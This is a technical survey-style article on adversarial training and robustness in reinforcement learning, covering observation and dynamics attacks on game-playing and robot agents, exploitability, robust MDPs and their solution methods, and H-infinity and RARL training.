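# Adversarial training of reinforcement learning agents

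## What does it mean to train a reinforcement learning agent against an adversary?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot's controller, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. An agent can master its task and still fail badly when someone tampers with its sensors, when the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one, or when an opponent plays in an unfamiliar style. Adversarial training methods are meant to prevent such failures by adding an adversary to the training process, meaning anything that an algorithm optimises to lower the agent's reward. The agent practises until it does well despite the adversary.

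The approach builds on two earlier ideas. Control engineers have designed controllers for the worst case since at least the 1980s, and in the mid-2010s computer-vision researchers began to train image classifiers on deliberately altered pictures. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) surveys the methods that apply both ideas to agents.

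### States, actions and rewards

The standard model of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $T(s'|s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward for each transition. Often the agent receives only an observation of the state, such as a camera image, and the model is then a partially observable MDP.

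A policy $\pi(a|s)$ is the rule by which the agent chooses: it gives the probability of each action in each state. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, or follows directly from one. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode,

$$R(\tau)=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r_t ,$$

where $\tau$ is the sequence of states and actions, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The value function $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the return an agent can expect if it starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$ from there on. The Q-value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same expectation when the agent takes action $a$ first.

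Two families of learning algorithm are common in this field. Q-learning estimates the Q-values of the best policy by moving each estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$. A deep Q-network (DQN) does this with a neural network and picks the action with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's weights so that actions that led to high returns become more likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular variant, keeps each adjustment small.

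### Where an adversary can act

An adversary can enter this loop at four points. First, it can corrupt the observation. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked an agent playing the video game Pong by drawing a fake ball below the real one, and the agent's paddle missed. The game continued unchanged. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) explains that any loss from this type of attack comes from the agent's own poor choice of action.

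An adversary can also apply physical forces to the agent. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper while a second learned policy applied forces to its foot. Some adversaries instead shift or replace the agent's action command. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) points out that this method limits the adversary's influence by design, but suits unreliable actions better than lasting disturbances to the dynamics.

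An adversary can also target the dynamics. A robot that learned to walk on carpet may have to walk on ice, or carry more mass than its simulator assumed. Pinto and colleagues argued for training with forces because the problems of disturbing forces and changed dynamics overlap. Higher friction, for example, acts like an extra force against the motion at the points of contact.

In a game, the adversary can also be the other player. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an opponent trained to beat the Go program KataGo. Using only legal moves, it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Amateurs could nevertheless beat this opponent.

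What the adversary attacks determines how the damage spreads. Schott and colleagues note in their survey that a corrupted observation affects the rest of an episode only if it changes the agent's decision at that step, whereas a change to the dynamics moves the agent to a different state and so affects everything afterwards. Other taxonomies include more targets; *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), for example, adds the rewards and the policy itself. Tampering with rewards works only during training, because a trained agent no longer needs its reward function.

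### The common objective

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Adversarial training looks for

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\xi\in\mathcal{B}}\;\mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau)\mid \pi,\xi\right],$$

where $\xi$ is an adversary and $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of adversaries allowed (where they act on the dynamics, this becomes an uncertainty set of transition probabilities). The formula reads from the inside out. For each policy, find the adversary that hurts it most; then choose the policy whose worst result is best. Suppose one policy earns 100 undisturbed and 20 under its worst adversary, while another earns 80 and 60. The objective selects the second, and the 20 points of lost clean return are the price of protection.

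Nobody can compute the inner minimum exactly for neural networks, so training algorithms approximate it, typically by updating the agent for a while against a fixed adversary and then the adversary against a fixed agent. The resulting policy has been trained only against the adversaries that the optimiser found. A more damaging one may exist inside $\mathcal{B}$, and much of the dispute over whether a given defence works is about whether anyone has searched hard enough for it.

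The size of $\mathcal{B}$ matters just as much. With an adversary of zero strength, training is ordinary reinforcement learning, while Pinto and colleagues note that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the agent from completing its task. The survey by Schott and colleagues describes the extreme case, in which a policy that must do equally well in every conceivable environment ends up giving every action the same probability.

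### Threat models

A threat model specifies what the adversary can change, by how much, and what it knows about the agent under attack, called the victim. A perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ usually limits the size of the change. For images, the most common form is $\|\tilde{x}-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$, which lets the attacker alter every pixel, but none by more than $\varepsilon$. An $\ell_1$ budget instead caps the total change, so the attacker can concentrate it in a few pixels. Any claim of robustness holds only within these limits. For instance, *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* excludes attacks that use image-generating diffusion models to alter the meaning of a scene, because those changes exceed $\varepsilon$.

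The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the network's architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most submit queries. A grey-box attacker falls between the two. Wang and colleagues worked with grey-box access. Their adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights, and KataGo's policy stayed fixed throughout. White-box access may seem unrealistic, but NIST explains that assuming it tests a system against the worst case. White-box attacks also include adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence.

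### Games and exploitability

When the adversary is a player with moves of its own, the max-min objective belongs to game theory. In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a given fixed opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, set out the link to the objective above: in these games the most that player 1 can guarantee equals the least to which player 2 can hold player 1. With $u(\pi,\sigma)$ as player 1's expected result when player 1 follows $\pi$ and the opponent follows $\sigma$,

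$$v^{*}=\max_{\pi}\min_{\sigma}u(\pi,\sigma)=\min_{\sigma}\max_{\pi}u(\pi,\sigma),$$

and $v^*$ is the value of the game. A player who follows an equilibrium strategy can expect at least this value whatever the opponent does, which is why *Student of Games* (2021) calls such play "perfect defence".

Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of that guarantee. For player 1, it is $v^{*}-\min_{\sigma}u(\pi,\sigma)$, the amount a best-responding opponent gains beyond the value of the game. For a pair of strategies, researchers average the two players' exploitabilities. In rock-paper-scissors, if a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the value of the game is 0. A player who always shows rock has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent who always shows paper wins every round. A player who picks each move with equal probability has an exploitability of 0.

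Calculating exploitability exactly requires a pass through the whole game tree, which is infeasible for Go with its roughly $10^{170}$ positions. Researchers can instead fix one player's policy, which makes that player part of the environment and turns the search for a best response into an ordinary single-agent learning problem. The opponent found by training gives a lower bound on exploitability, since a better one may exist.

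Exploitability alone can mislead. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that has one obscure losing line with a program that always resigns. A perfect opponent beats both every time, so both are maximally exploitable. The researchers therefore suggest also asking how much training an opponent needs to find the weakness.

### The Atari attacks of 2017

Computer-vision researchers had known for some years that tiny, calculated changes to an image can make a classifier give a wrong answer. In January 2017, Behzadan and Munir reported the same weakness in a DQN playing Pong in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, and proposed using it during training to steer the network towards a policy chosen by the attacker. A month later, Huang and colleagues published the first broad study of attacks on trained agents. They covered four Atari games (Chopper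 Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and three learning algorithms: DQN and two methods that train a policy directly, TRPO and A3C.

Their tool was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), borrowed from image classification. It takes the action the agent currently prefers and computes, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would make that action less likely. It then moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction:

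$$\eta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\right),$$

where $x$ is the input, $\theta$ the network's weights, $y$ its output over actions, and $J$ a loss that grows as the preferred action loses probability. One such calculation per input suffices.

On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a budget of $\varepsilon=0.001$ cut the agent's return by half or more in many cases. That is about a quarter of one grey level in an ordinary 8-bit image, so saving the picture in that format erases the change, and an attacker who could only edit the 8-bit image could not make it. The result is therefore better read as a measure of the networks' sensitivity than as a practical attack. The $\ell_1$ version, which did the most damage at equal $\varepsilon$, is easier to imagine in use. The agents received four stacked frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, so with the same $\varepsilon$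 the attacker could switch about 28 of them from black to white.

Huang and colleagues also tried attacking without access to the victim's network. They trained a substitute policy on the same game, computed perturbations against it, and added them to the victim's observations. The attack was weaker when the substitute came from a different run of the victim's algorithm, and weaker still when it came from a different algorithm. It still lowered returns significantly in most games, so keeping the weights secret was a poor defence.

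Algorithms newer than those of 2017 are still vulnerable. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tested 192 combinations of attack and defence on DQN, PPO and a third algorithm, SAC, in a lunar-landing task and a motorway-driving task. Some common defences reduced the agents' performance more than the attacks did. All seven defences in its library filter observations at run time without changing the policy, so this result does not apply to adversarial training. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) illustrates what retraining can add. In a single illustrative episode under an FGSM attack with $\varepsilon=0.20$, an ordinary PPO policy moved erratically and reached one of four goals, while a PPO policy trained against perturbed observations reached all four. The adversarially trained policy also had the higher success rate across the attack strengths tested.

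### Why an agent is harder to protect than an image classifier

The attack by Huang and colleagues treated each input as a separate classification problem. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) saw that an attacker could do better by planning when to strike. An episode of $L$ steps allows $2^L$ choices of which steps to attack. Success is measured by the reward lost, and many wrong actions barely affect reward. In Pong, for example, a perturbation does nothing while the ball is far from the paddle. Their timed attack perturbed the input only when the gap between the probabilities of the agent's most and least preferred actions exceeded a threshold, a sign that the choice mattered. The perturbation then pushed the agent towards the least preferred action. Across five Atari games, this reduced reward as much as attacking every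 step, while perturbing only about 25% of them.

*Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) shows that the timing of an attack affects how well it works. In Pong, attacking only when the agent's own value estimate was high took about 120 perturbations per episode and worked much better than attacking every tenth frame, which took 125. *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019) completely deceived a DQN policy in Breakout by attacking only 1% of frames.

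Lin and colleagues also steered agents toward a state chosen by the attacker. A video-prediction model forecast where different action sequences would lead, and a planner sampled 2,000 sequences and refined the 400 that ended closest to the target. A perturbation then induced the agent to take the first action of the plan, and the attacker made a new plan after each step. The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games, with targets up to 40 steps away. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where randomly appearing enemies made the forecasts unreliable. Training only against frame-by-frame noise does not expose an agent to this kind of planned attack.

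An agent's errors also compound. While a classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't affect the next, an agent's wrong turn changes what it observes from then on. It may end up in a region where it has little experience and make further mistakes there.

Adversarial training is harder for an agent than for a classifier mainly because the agent gathers its own data. A classifier learns from a fixed collection of images, and a picture of a cat is still labeled "cat" after a small distortion. The states an agent learns from depend on its current policy and on the adversary's attacks. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent under too strong an attack may never reach the reward, and so have no signal to improve from, while too weak an attack teaches it nothing about robustness. In the paper's example, an agent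 on open ground can recover even when the adversary hides nearly everything it sees. The same attack on a narrow bridge makes crossing virtually impossible, even with unlimited training, and if the bridge is the only route, the agent has nothing to learn from.

No single attack strength $\varepsilon$ suits both places, so Schott and colleagues propose varying it with the state. They choose the strength so that an agent adapted to the attack could still recover a set fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between the worst-case return and the clean return. If those returns are 20 and 100 and $\alpha$ is one half, the adapted agent must still be able to achieve a return of at least 60. In their experiments, training with intermediate values of $\alpha$ produced policies that kept their clean performance and withstood a wider range of attack strengths than policies trained at a fixed or randomly drawn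 strength.

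## How is the best policy computed when the rules of the environment are uncertain?

When the adversary acts on the dynamics, the max-min objective becomes a planning problem called a robust MDP. A robust MDP replaces an ordinary MDP's single table of transition probabilities with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ of such tables, and the planner looks for the policy with the highest return under the worst table in the set. The imagined opponent who picks that table is conventionally called "nature".

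Statistical error originally motivated this research. Planners usually have to estimate transition probabilities from data, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) warned in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that the best policy can be very sensitive to mistakes in these estimates. Work on the problem goes back at least to Satia and Lave in 1973. The modern theory began when Nilim and El Ghaoui and, independently, Iyengar, in *Robust dynamic programming* (a 2002 report published in a journal in 2005), showed how to solve a large class of robust MDPs with little more computation than ordinary planning requires. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2013) later extended the theory to a wider class.

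### Two paths

Suppose a robot can take two paths to its goal. The short path reaches the goal with probability 0.9, for a reward of 10, and otherwise ends in a ditch, for a reward of 0, so its expected value is 9. The long path always yields 8, and the planner's model of it is exact. An ordinary planner picks the short path.

But the 0.9 is only an estimate. One way to allow for error is to let nature use any distribution $p$ whose L1 distance from the estimate $\hat p$ is at most $\beta$:

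$$\|p-\hat p\|_1=\sum_{s'}|p(s')-\hat p(s')|\le\beta .$$

Nature must take any probability it adds to one outcome from another, and the L1 distance counts both changes, so a radius of 0.4 lets nature move 0.2 of probability from the goal to the ditch. The short path is then worth $0.7\times 10=7$, so the robust planner takes the long one.

For a general radius $\beta$, the short path is worth $10(0.9-\beta/2)=9-5\beta$ in the worst case. This equals 8 at $\beta=0.2$, so the best choice changes there. Some papers use total variation distance, which is half the L1 distance, and on that scale the choice changes at 0.1. At an L1 radius of 0.4, the cautious choice earns the robot 1 less per trip than the short path if the estimate was right, and 1 more if the true probability is 0.7.

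### The robust Bellman equation

In a longer task the value of the next state is itself uncertain, because nature will interfere there too. The Bellman equation of ordinary planning handles such chains by defining the value of each state through the values of the states that can follow it. Its robust version adds a minimum:

$$v(s)=\max_{a}\;\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\left[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\right],$$

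where $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ contains the next-state distributions that nature may use after action $a$ in state $s$.

The unknown $v$ appears on both sides. Write $Tv$ for the result of putting a list of values $v$ into the right-hand side. A solution is a list that $T$ leaves unchanged, and exactly one exists because $T$ is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two lists closer together. To see why, take two lists $v$ and $w$ that differ by at most $d$ in any state. For every action and every distribution $p$, the sum computed with $v$ exceeds the sum computed with $w$ by at most $\gamma d$, since $p$ only averages the differences and $\gamma$ then shrinks them. Minimising over $p$ and maximising over $a$ cannot widen the gap, because the same bound holds for every choice. So $Tv\le Tw+\gamma d$ in every state, and the same argument with $v$ and $w$ exchanged gives

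$$\|Tv-Tw\|_\infty\le\gamma\,\|v-w\|_\infty .$$

Robust value iteration uses this fact directly:

1. Start with any values, for example zero in every state.
2. For each state and action, find the distribution in $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ that gives the lowest expected reward plus discounted next value.
3. Set the state's new value to the best of these worst cases.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no value changes by more than $\epsilon(1-\gamma)$, then choose in each state the action with the best worst case.

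Each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.9$, 44 sweeps reduce the error to under 1% of its initial size. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves that the stopping test leaves every value within $\epsilon$ of its true value, and that the resulting policy's worst-case return is within $2\epsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ of the best possible. For $\gamma=0.9$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the loss is at most 0.18.

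Step 2 causes the extra work. Iyengar timed both methods on random problems with 500 states and 10 actions. Ordinary value iteration took about 154 sweeps and 4.7 seconds, while the robust version took 151 sweeps and 8.8 seconds. At 2,000 states, the ordinary version took 136 seconds and the robust version took 650, although neither program was optimised.

### Solving the inner minimum

For an L1 set, step 2 mostly requires sorting the possible next states by their reward plus discounted value. Nature then moves $\beta/2$ of probability to the worst outcome, taking it from the best outcomes first. Suppose the outcomes are worth 10, 6 and 0, with estimated probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and the radius $\beta$ is 0.4. Nature takes all 0.1 from the best outcome and another 0.1 from the middle one, which lowers the expected value from 4.6 to 3. *Fast Bellman Updates for Robust MDPs* (Ho, Petrik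 and Wiesemann, 2018) gives an exact algorithm for this step. With the plain L1 distance, its running time grows only slightly faster than the number of states, and the method also extends to weighted L1 distances.

Another common choice limits the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(p\|\hat p)=\sum_{s'}p(s')\ln\frac{p(s')}{\hat p(s')}\le t .$$

Here nature must choose a whole distribution, but convex duality reduces the problem to a search for a single number $\lambda$. With $u(s')$ as the reward plus discounted value of outcome $s'$, the worst-case expectation equals

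$$\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\left\{-\lambda t-\lambda\ln\sum_{s'}\hat p(s')\,e^{-u(s')/\lambda}\right\}.$$

The worst distribution multiplies each estimated probability by $e^{-u(s')/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to sum to one, so bad outcomes gain weight smoothly. Nilim and El Ghaoui's shorter conference paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, finds $\lambda$ by bisection, which halves the search interval at each step. In the two-path example, the choice of path changes at $t\approx0.044$. At that point, the best $\lambda$ is about 12.3, and the worst distribution raises the probability of the ditch from 0.1 to 0.2.

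The two shapes protect against different errors. An L1 set allows transitions to states never observed after that action, even ones on the far side of the robot's map. A KL set of this form assigns zero probability to every transition whose estimated probability is zero. This rules out such implausible jumps, but gives no protection against real transitions that are missing from the data.

### Rectangularity

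The robust Bellman equation assumes that nature can pick the worst distribution for one state and action without restricting its choices elsewhere. Sets with this property are called rectangular because, in a rectangle, any allowed horizontal coordinate can be paired with any allowed vertical one. In an sa-rectangular set, nature chooses separately for each state-action pair. In an s-rectangular set, it chooses separately for each state, but its choices for different actions in that state may depend on one another.

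An example adapted from Grand-Clément illustrates the difference. An agent repeatedly chooses between two doors. One door leads to a room with a reward of 1, the other leads to an empty room, and the agent returns to the doors from either room. Door 1 leads to the reward with probability $p$, and door 2 with probability $1-p$.

- If nature sets one $p$ between 0 and 1 for both doors, the set is s-rectangular. An agent that always takes the same door earns nothing in the worst case, because nature makes that door the bad one. An agent that tosses a coin finds the reward half the time whatever $p$ is. With $\gamma=0.9$ its return is about 2.37, so the best policy must randomise.
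- If nature can set each door separately, the set is sa-rectangular. Nature then puts an empty room behind both, and the agent earns nothing with or without a coin.

Randomisation helps only where nature's choices for different actions are tied together. For sa-rectangular sets, there is always an optimal policy that is deterministic. For s-rectangular sets, Grand-Clément shows that the agent never needs to mix more than one plus the number of independent directions in which nature can vary the state's probabilities. The doors example has one such direction, so the agent needs to mix at most two actions.

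If an s-rectangular set is also convex and closed, some best policy needs no memory of the past, the same policy is best from every starting state, and the result doesn't depend on whether the agent or nature commits first. Without convexity, memory can help. Suppose nature must choose either $p=0$ or $p=1$ and can't change it later. An agent with a memory can toss a coin on the first visit, see which room it enters, and take the right door from then on. Its return is about 4.29 instead of 2.37. If nature can also choose $p=0.5$, the agent learns nothing useful from the first visit and the advantage disappears.

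Without rectangularity, even evaluating a fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means that an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Grand-Clément proves this using a well-known hard problem, deciding whether a network of cities contains a tour that visits each city exactly once and returns to the start. The agent has only one action and earns 1 whenever it is in the starting city. Nature chooses the transition probabilities along the roads, but the probabilities of entering each city must also sum to one, which ties the choices at different cities together. To minimize the agent's return, nature delays its return to the start as long as possible, and the longest conceivable delay is achievable only if the tour exists. Computing the worst-case return would therefore reveal whether there is such a tour.

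Grand-Clément also proves that the robust Bellman equation gives the right answer for every choice of rewards, starting distribution and discount factor only if the set's convex hull (the smallest convex set containing it) is s-rectangular. For other sets, $T$ is still a contraction and value iteration converges, but to the worst-case value over a larger, rectangular set, which may be too pessimistic.

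For rectangular problems, *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) considers the problem of deciding whether the best worst-case value exceeds a given threshold. A polynomial-time algorithm for this would also solve parity games, a class of infinite two-player games on graphs, in polynomial time, and whether that is possible was a long-standing open question. Value iteration doesn't settle whether such an algorithm exists, because the number of sweeps grows roughly in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which becomes very large as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

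### Risk measures and regularisation

A robust planner can behave exactly like a risk-averse planner that knows the probabilities. Conditional value at risk at level $\alpha$, one measure of risk, is the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. For the short path and $\alpha=0.5$, the worst half consists of the ditch with probability 0.1 and the goal with probability 0.4, so the average is $(0.1\times0+0.4\times10)/0.5=8$. A robust planner gets the same number by planning for the worst case when any probability can be multiplied by at most $1/\alpha=2$, which doubles the chance of the ditch. More generally, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proved in *Coherent Measures of Risk* that every risk measure that satisfies a few consistency conditions is a worst-case expectation over some set of distributions.

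Over many steps, the match between risk-averse and robust planning depends on where the planner applies the risk measure. Applying it separately at each step corresponds to a rectangular uncertainty set, which lets an adversary choose the transition probabilities independently at each step. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) showed that applying conditional value at risk to the whole return instead corresponds to an adversary whose total distortion of those probabilities is limited over the episode.

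The L1 solution leads to a second connection. As long as the best outcome has at least $\beta/2$ of probability to give up, the worst-case expectation is

$$\sum_{s'}\hat p(s')u(s')-\frac{\beta}{2}\left(\max_{s'}u(s')-\min_{s'}u(s')\right).$$

Planning under uncertain rules can be treated as ordinary planning with a penalty on the spread of the outcomes, a form of regularisation. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) developed this idea in *Twice Regularized MDPs and the Equivalence Between Robustness and Regularization*. If the rewards are uncertain within a ball of radius $\alpha^r$, the worst case reduces the expected reward in state $s$ by $\alpha^r\|\pi_s\|$, where $\pi_s$ is the list of action probabilities in that state. With the Euclidean norm, a policy that always takes one action incurs the full penalty, while one that spreads its choice evenly over four actions incurs half. Uncertain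 transitions add a second penalty, $\gamma\alpha^P\|v\|\,\|\pi_s\|$, which also grows with the size of the state values $v$. A planner can subtract both terms without solving a minimisation in every state. *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (2022) also uses regularisation to develop faster algorithms.

### Does robustness need more data?

So far the planner has had its estimate $\hat p$ from the start. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, asked how many samples a learner needs to find a policy whose worst-case value is within $\epsilon$ of the best. They assumed a simulator of the nominal environment that returns a random next state for any state and action on request. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,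 ordinary reinforcement learning needs

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2}$$

samples. For a total-variation set of radius $\sigma$ the number is

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\max\{1-\gamma,\sigma\}\,\epsilon^2},$$

which is never larger. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\sigma=0.2$ it is about 20 times smaller. The reason is that nature can move a fifth of the probability to the worst state at every step, so no state can be very much better than another, and the learner has a narrower range of values to estimate.

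The result reverses for sets based on the chi-square divergence, $\sum_{s'}(p(s')-\hat p(s'))^2/\hat p(s')$. At a radius around 1, the number of samples required rises to the order of $SA/((1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2)$, about 100 times the ordinary figure when $\gamma=0.99$. This divergence lets nature greatly inflate the probability of a rare event, so the learner has to estimate rare events accurately. Whether robustness makes learning harder or easier therefore depends on the choice of set. With total variation, the learner needs less data partly because the pessimistic target leaves out differences between states that would matter in the real environment.

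### Are worst-case policies too cautious?

Critics object that rectangular sets allow combinations of worst cases that could never occur together. For example, a robot may not know how slippery a building's floor is, but the friction is probably similar throughout. With a rectangular set, the worst-case friction can be different at each spot, and even for each direction of travel. The robot may then give up a good route to guard against a floor that is slippery wherever it needs to brake and sticky wherever it needs to slide.

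Estimating the sets from data can make this worse. If each of 1,000 state-action pairs has a 95% confidence region, about 50 of those regions would not contain the true values. A planner who wants all of them to contain the true values has to enlarge every region.

One response is to use uncertainty sets that are not rectangular. In *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), Goyal and Grand-Clément wrote every transition distribution as a mixture of a few underlying factors. Nature chooses each factor separately, but a change to one affects all the states that depend on it. The planner can find the best policy with a form of value iteration that updates one number per factor. In *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012), Mannor, Mebel and Xu capped the number of states in which nature may depart from the estimate. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025)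 studies another non-rectangular family. Each of these needs its own algorithm because the standard equation fails outside rectangular sets.

The data can also determine the size of the set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010), the working paper behind the article by Wiesemann and colleagues, builds a region that contains the true probabilities with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. With the same confidence, the best policy for that region performs at least as well as its computed worst case. For KL sets, Iyengar used a standard approximation to derive the radius $t=F^{-1}(0.95)/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of observations of a state-action pair and $F$ is the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of possible next states.

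In the two-path example there are two outcomes and $F^{-1}(0.95)\approx3.84$. After 36 successes in 40 trips, the radius is 0.048, just above the flipping point of 0.044, and the planner takes the long path. After 45 successes in 50 trips, the success rate is the same but the radius has shrunk to 0.038. The short path is now worth about 8.08 in the worst case, and the planner takes it. This caution fades as evidence accumulates, provided the robot will act in the same environment where it collected its data, since a set fitted to data from a dry floor is of little use for predicting what happens on ice.

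Iyengar also compared robust and ordinary policies on randomly generated problems in which the agent must decide when to stop and collect a reward. At 95% confidence, the robust policy's return was roughly 15% lower than the ordinary policy's when the estimated probabilities were correct. In the worst case, its return was more than 2.5 times as high. The two policies differed in only a few states, which may explain how the robust policy gained so much in the worst case while losing so little when the estimates were correct. The problems were small and all of one type, and Iyengar described the results as preliminary.

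Two further proposals soften the worst-case criterion. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* uses several nested sets, each with its own confidence level, so that a planner can treat remote possibilities differently from likely ones. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) considers policies that tie for the best worst-case performance. These policies may perform very differently when the environment is less adversarial, and a planner can choose among them on that basis without worsening its worst case.

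### Why deep agents seldom use the exact method

Exact robust value iteration stores a value for every state and visits every state in each sweep. The Atari agents attacked in 2017 received 28,224 numbers at a time, which have far too many possible combinations to list in a table. Even when the states fit in a table, the computation adds up. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that evaluating the robust Bellman operator can take too much computation to be practical.

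A neural network can replace the table, but the inner minimum is still hard to compute. Ordinary Q-learning doesn't need the transition probabilities, because it can use a single observed next state for each update, and over many visits these samples average out to the right expectation. This doesn't work for a worst case, which is not an average of samples. For an L1 set, the agent would have to find the state with the lowest value, and a network can assign absurdly low values to inputs that never occur. With the KL formula, if the agent replaces the sum inside the logarithm with a single observed outcome, the exponential and the logarithm cancel, the best $\lambda$ is zero, and the formula returns the ordinary value with no protection. The agent would need many samples from the same state and action, which are available in a simulator but usually not on a robot in the field.

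Choosing a realistic uncertainty set is also hard. An engineer may know that a robot's mass could be 20% off, but that is hard to convert into a radius around a distribution over camera images. Deep reinforcement learning researchers therefore tend to treat the problem as a game instead of solving the equation directly. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the robust objective amounts to a zero-sum game in which one player picks the policy and the other picks the dynamics. A learned disturbance agent, such as the one Pinto and colleagues trained to push on Hopper's foot, can act as the second player and approximate the inner minimum by trial and error.

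## Can a learned agent that applies disturbances make a robot policy more robust?

The idea of training a controller against a learned disturbance agent is older than deep reinforcement learning. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (journal version 2005), Morimoto and Doya took it from H-infinity control, a branch of control engineering in which the designer prepares for the most harmful disturbance instead of a typical one.

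### H-infinity control

An H-infinity controller limits how much error a disturbance can cause. Let $z$ be the error, such as a pendulum's distance from upright, and $w$ the disturbing force. The controller must satisfy

$$\int z^2\,dt\le\eta^2\int w^2\,dt$$

for every possible force, where $\eta$ is a limit set by the engineer. This amounts to a game in which the controller minimises, and a disturbance agent maximises,

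$$\int\left(z^2-\eta^2w^2\right)dt .$$

The disturbance agent is rewarded for the errors it causes and penalized $\eta^2$ for each unit of squared force, so it pushes only where the reward exceeds the penalty.

The same design protects against mistakes in the model. A pendulum that is heavier than its model assumes moves as if an extra force were acting on it, and that force depends on the pendulum's own motion. Errors in the motion therefore produce force, which causes further errors. If the controller keeps the rate at which force produces error to at most $\eta$, and the modelling mistake turns error into force at a rate below $1/\eta$, the product of the two rates is less than one and the system remains stable.

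Morimoto and Doya added a term to the reward that penalizes the disturbance agent for large disturbances $w$, which gives $r+\eta^2w^2$. They trained three components together: an actor that tries to raise the total, a disturbance agent that tries to lower it, and a critic that estimates the value of each state. In tests on a simulated pendulum near the upright position, where H-infinity theory gives an exact solution, the learned values converged to that solution. The harder task was to swing the pendulum up from below. Under the original conditions, with a weight of 1 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.01, both the robust controller and an ordinary one succeeded, and the ordinary one needed fewer swings. With a weight of 3 kg and a coefficient of 0.3, only the robust controller succeeded.

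Morimoto and Atkeson (2002) applied a worst-case criterion to a simulated two-legged robot with five links. The robot could walk under unknown disturbances that made two conventional controllers fail.

### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

Pinto and colleagues extended the approach to deep neural networks with robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), a zero-sum game between an agent and an adversary. At each step, both observe the state, the agent moves the robot's joints, and the adversary applies forces to the robot's body. The agent receives the reward $r$ and the adversary receives $-r$. This adversary is not penalized for using force, but the force it can apply is limited.

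The designer decides where the forces act, and can aim them at the robot's weak points. Since the adversary exists only in simulation, it can also have powers that the agent lacks, such as suddenly changing the friction or the robot's mass. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Give both policies random initial weights.
2. Hold the adversary fixed. Run episodes in which both players act, and update the agent's policy to raise its return. Do this for a set number of rounds.
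3. Hold the agent fixed. Run new episodes and update the adversary's policy to lower the agent's return, again for a set number of rounds.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until training ends.

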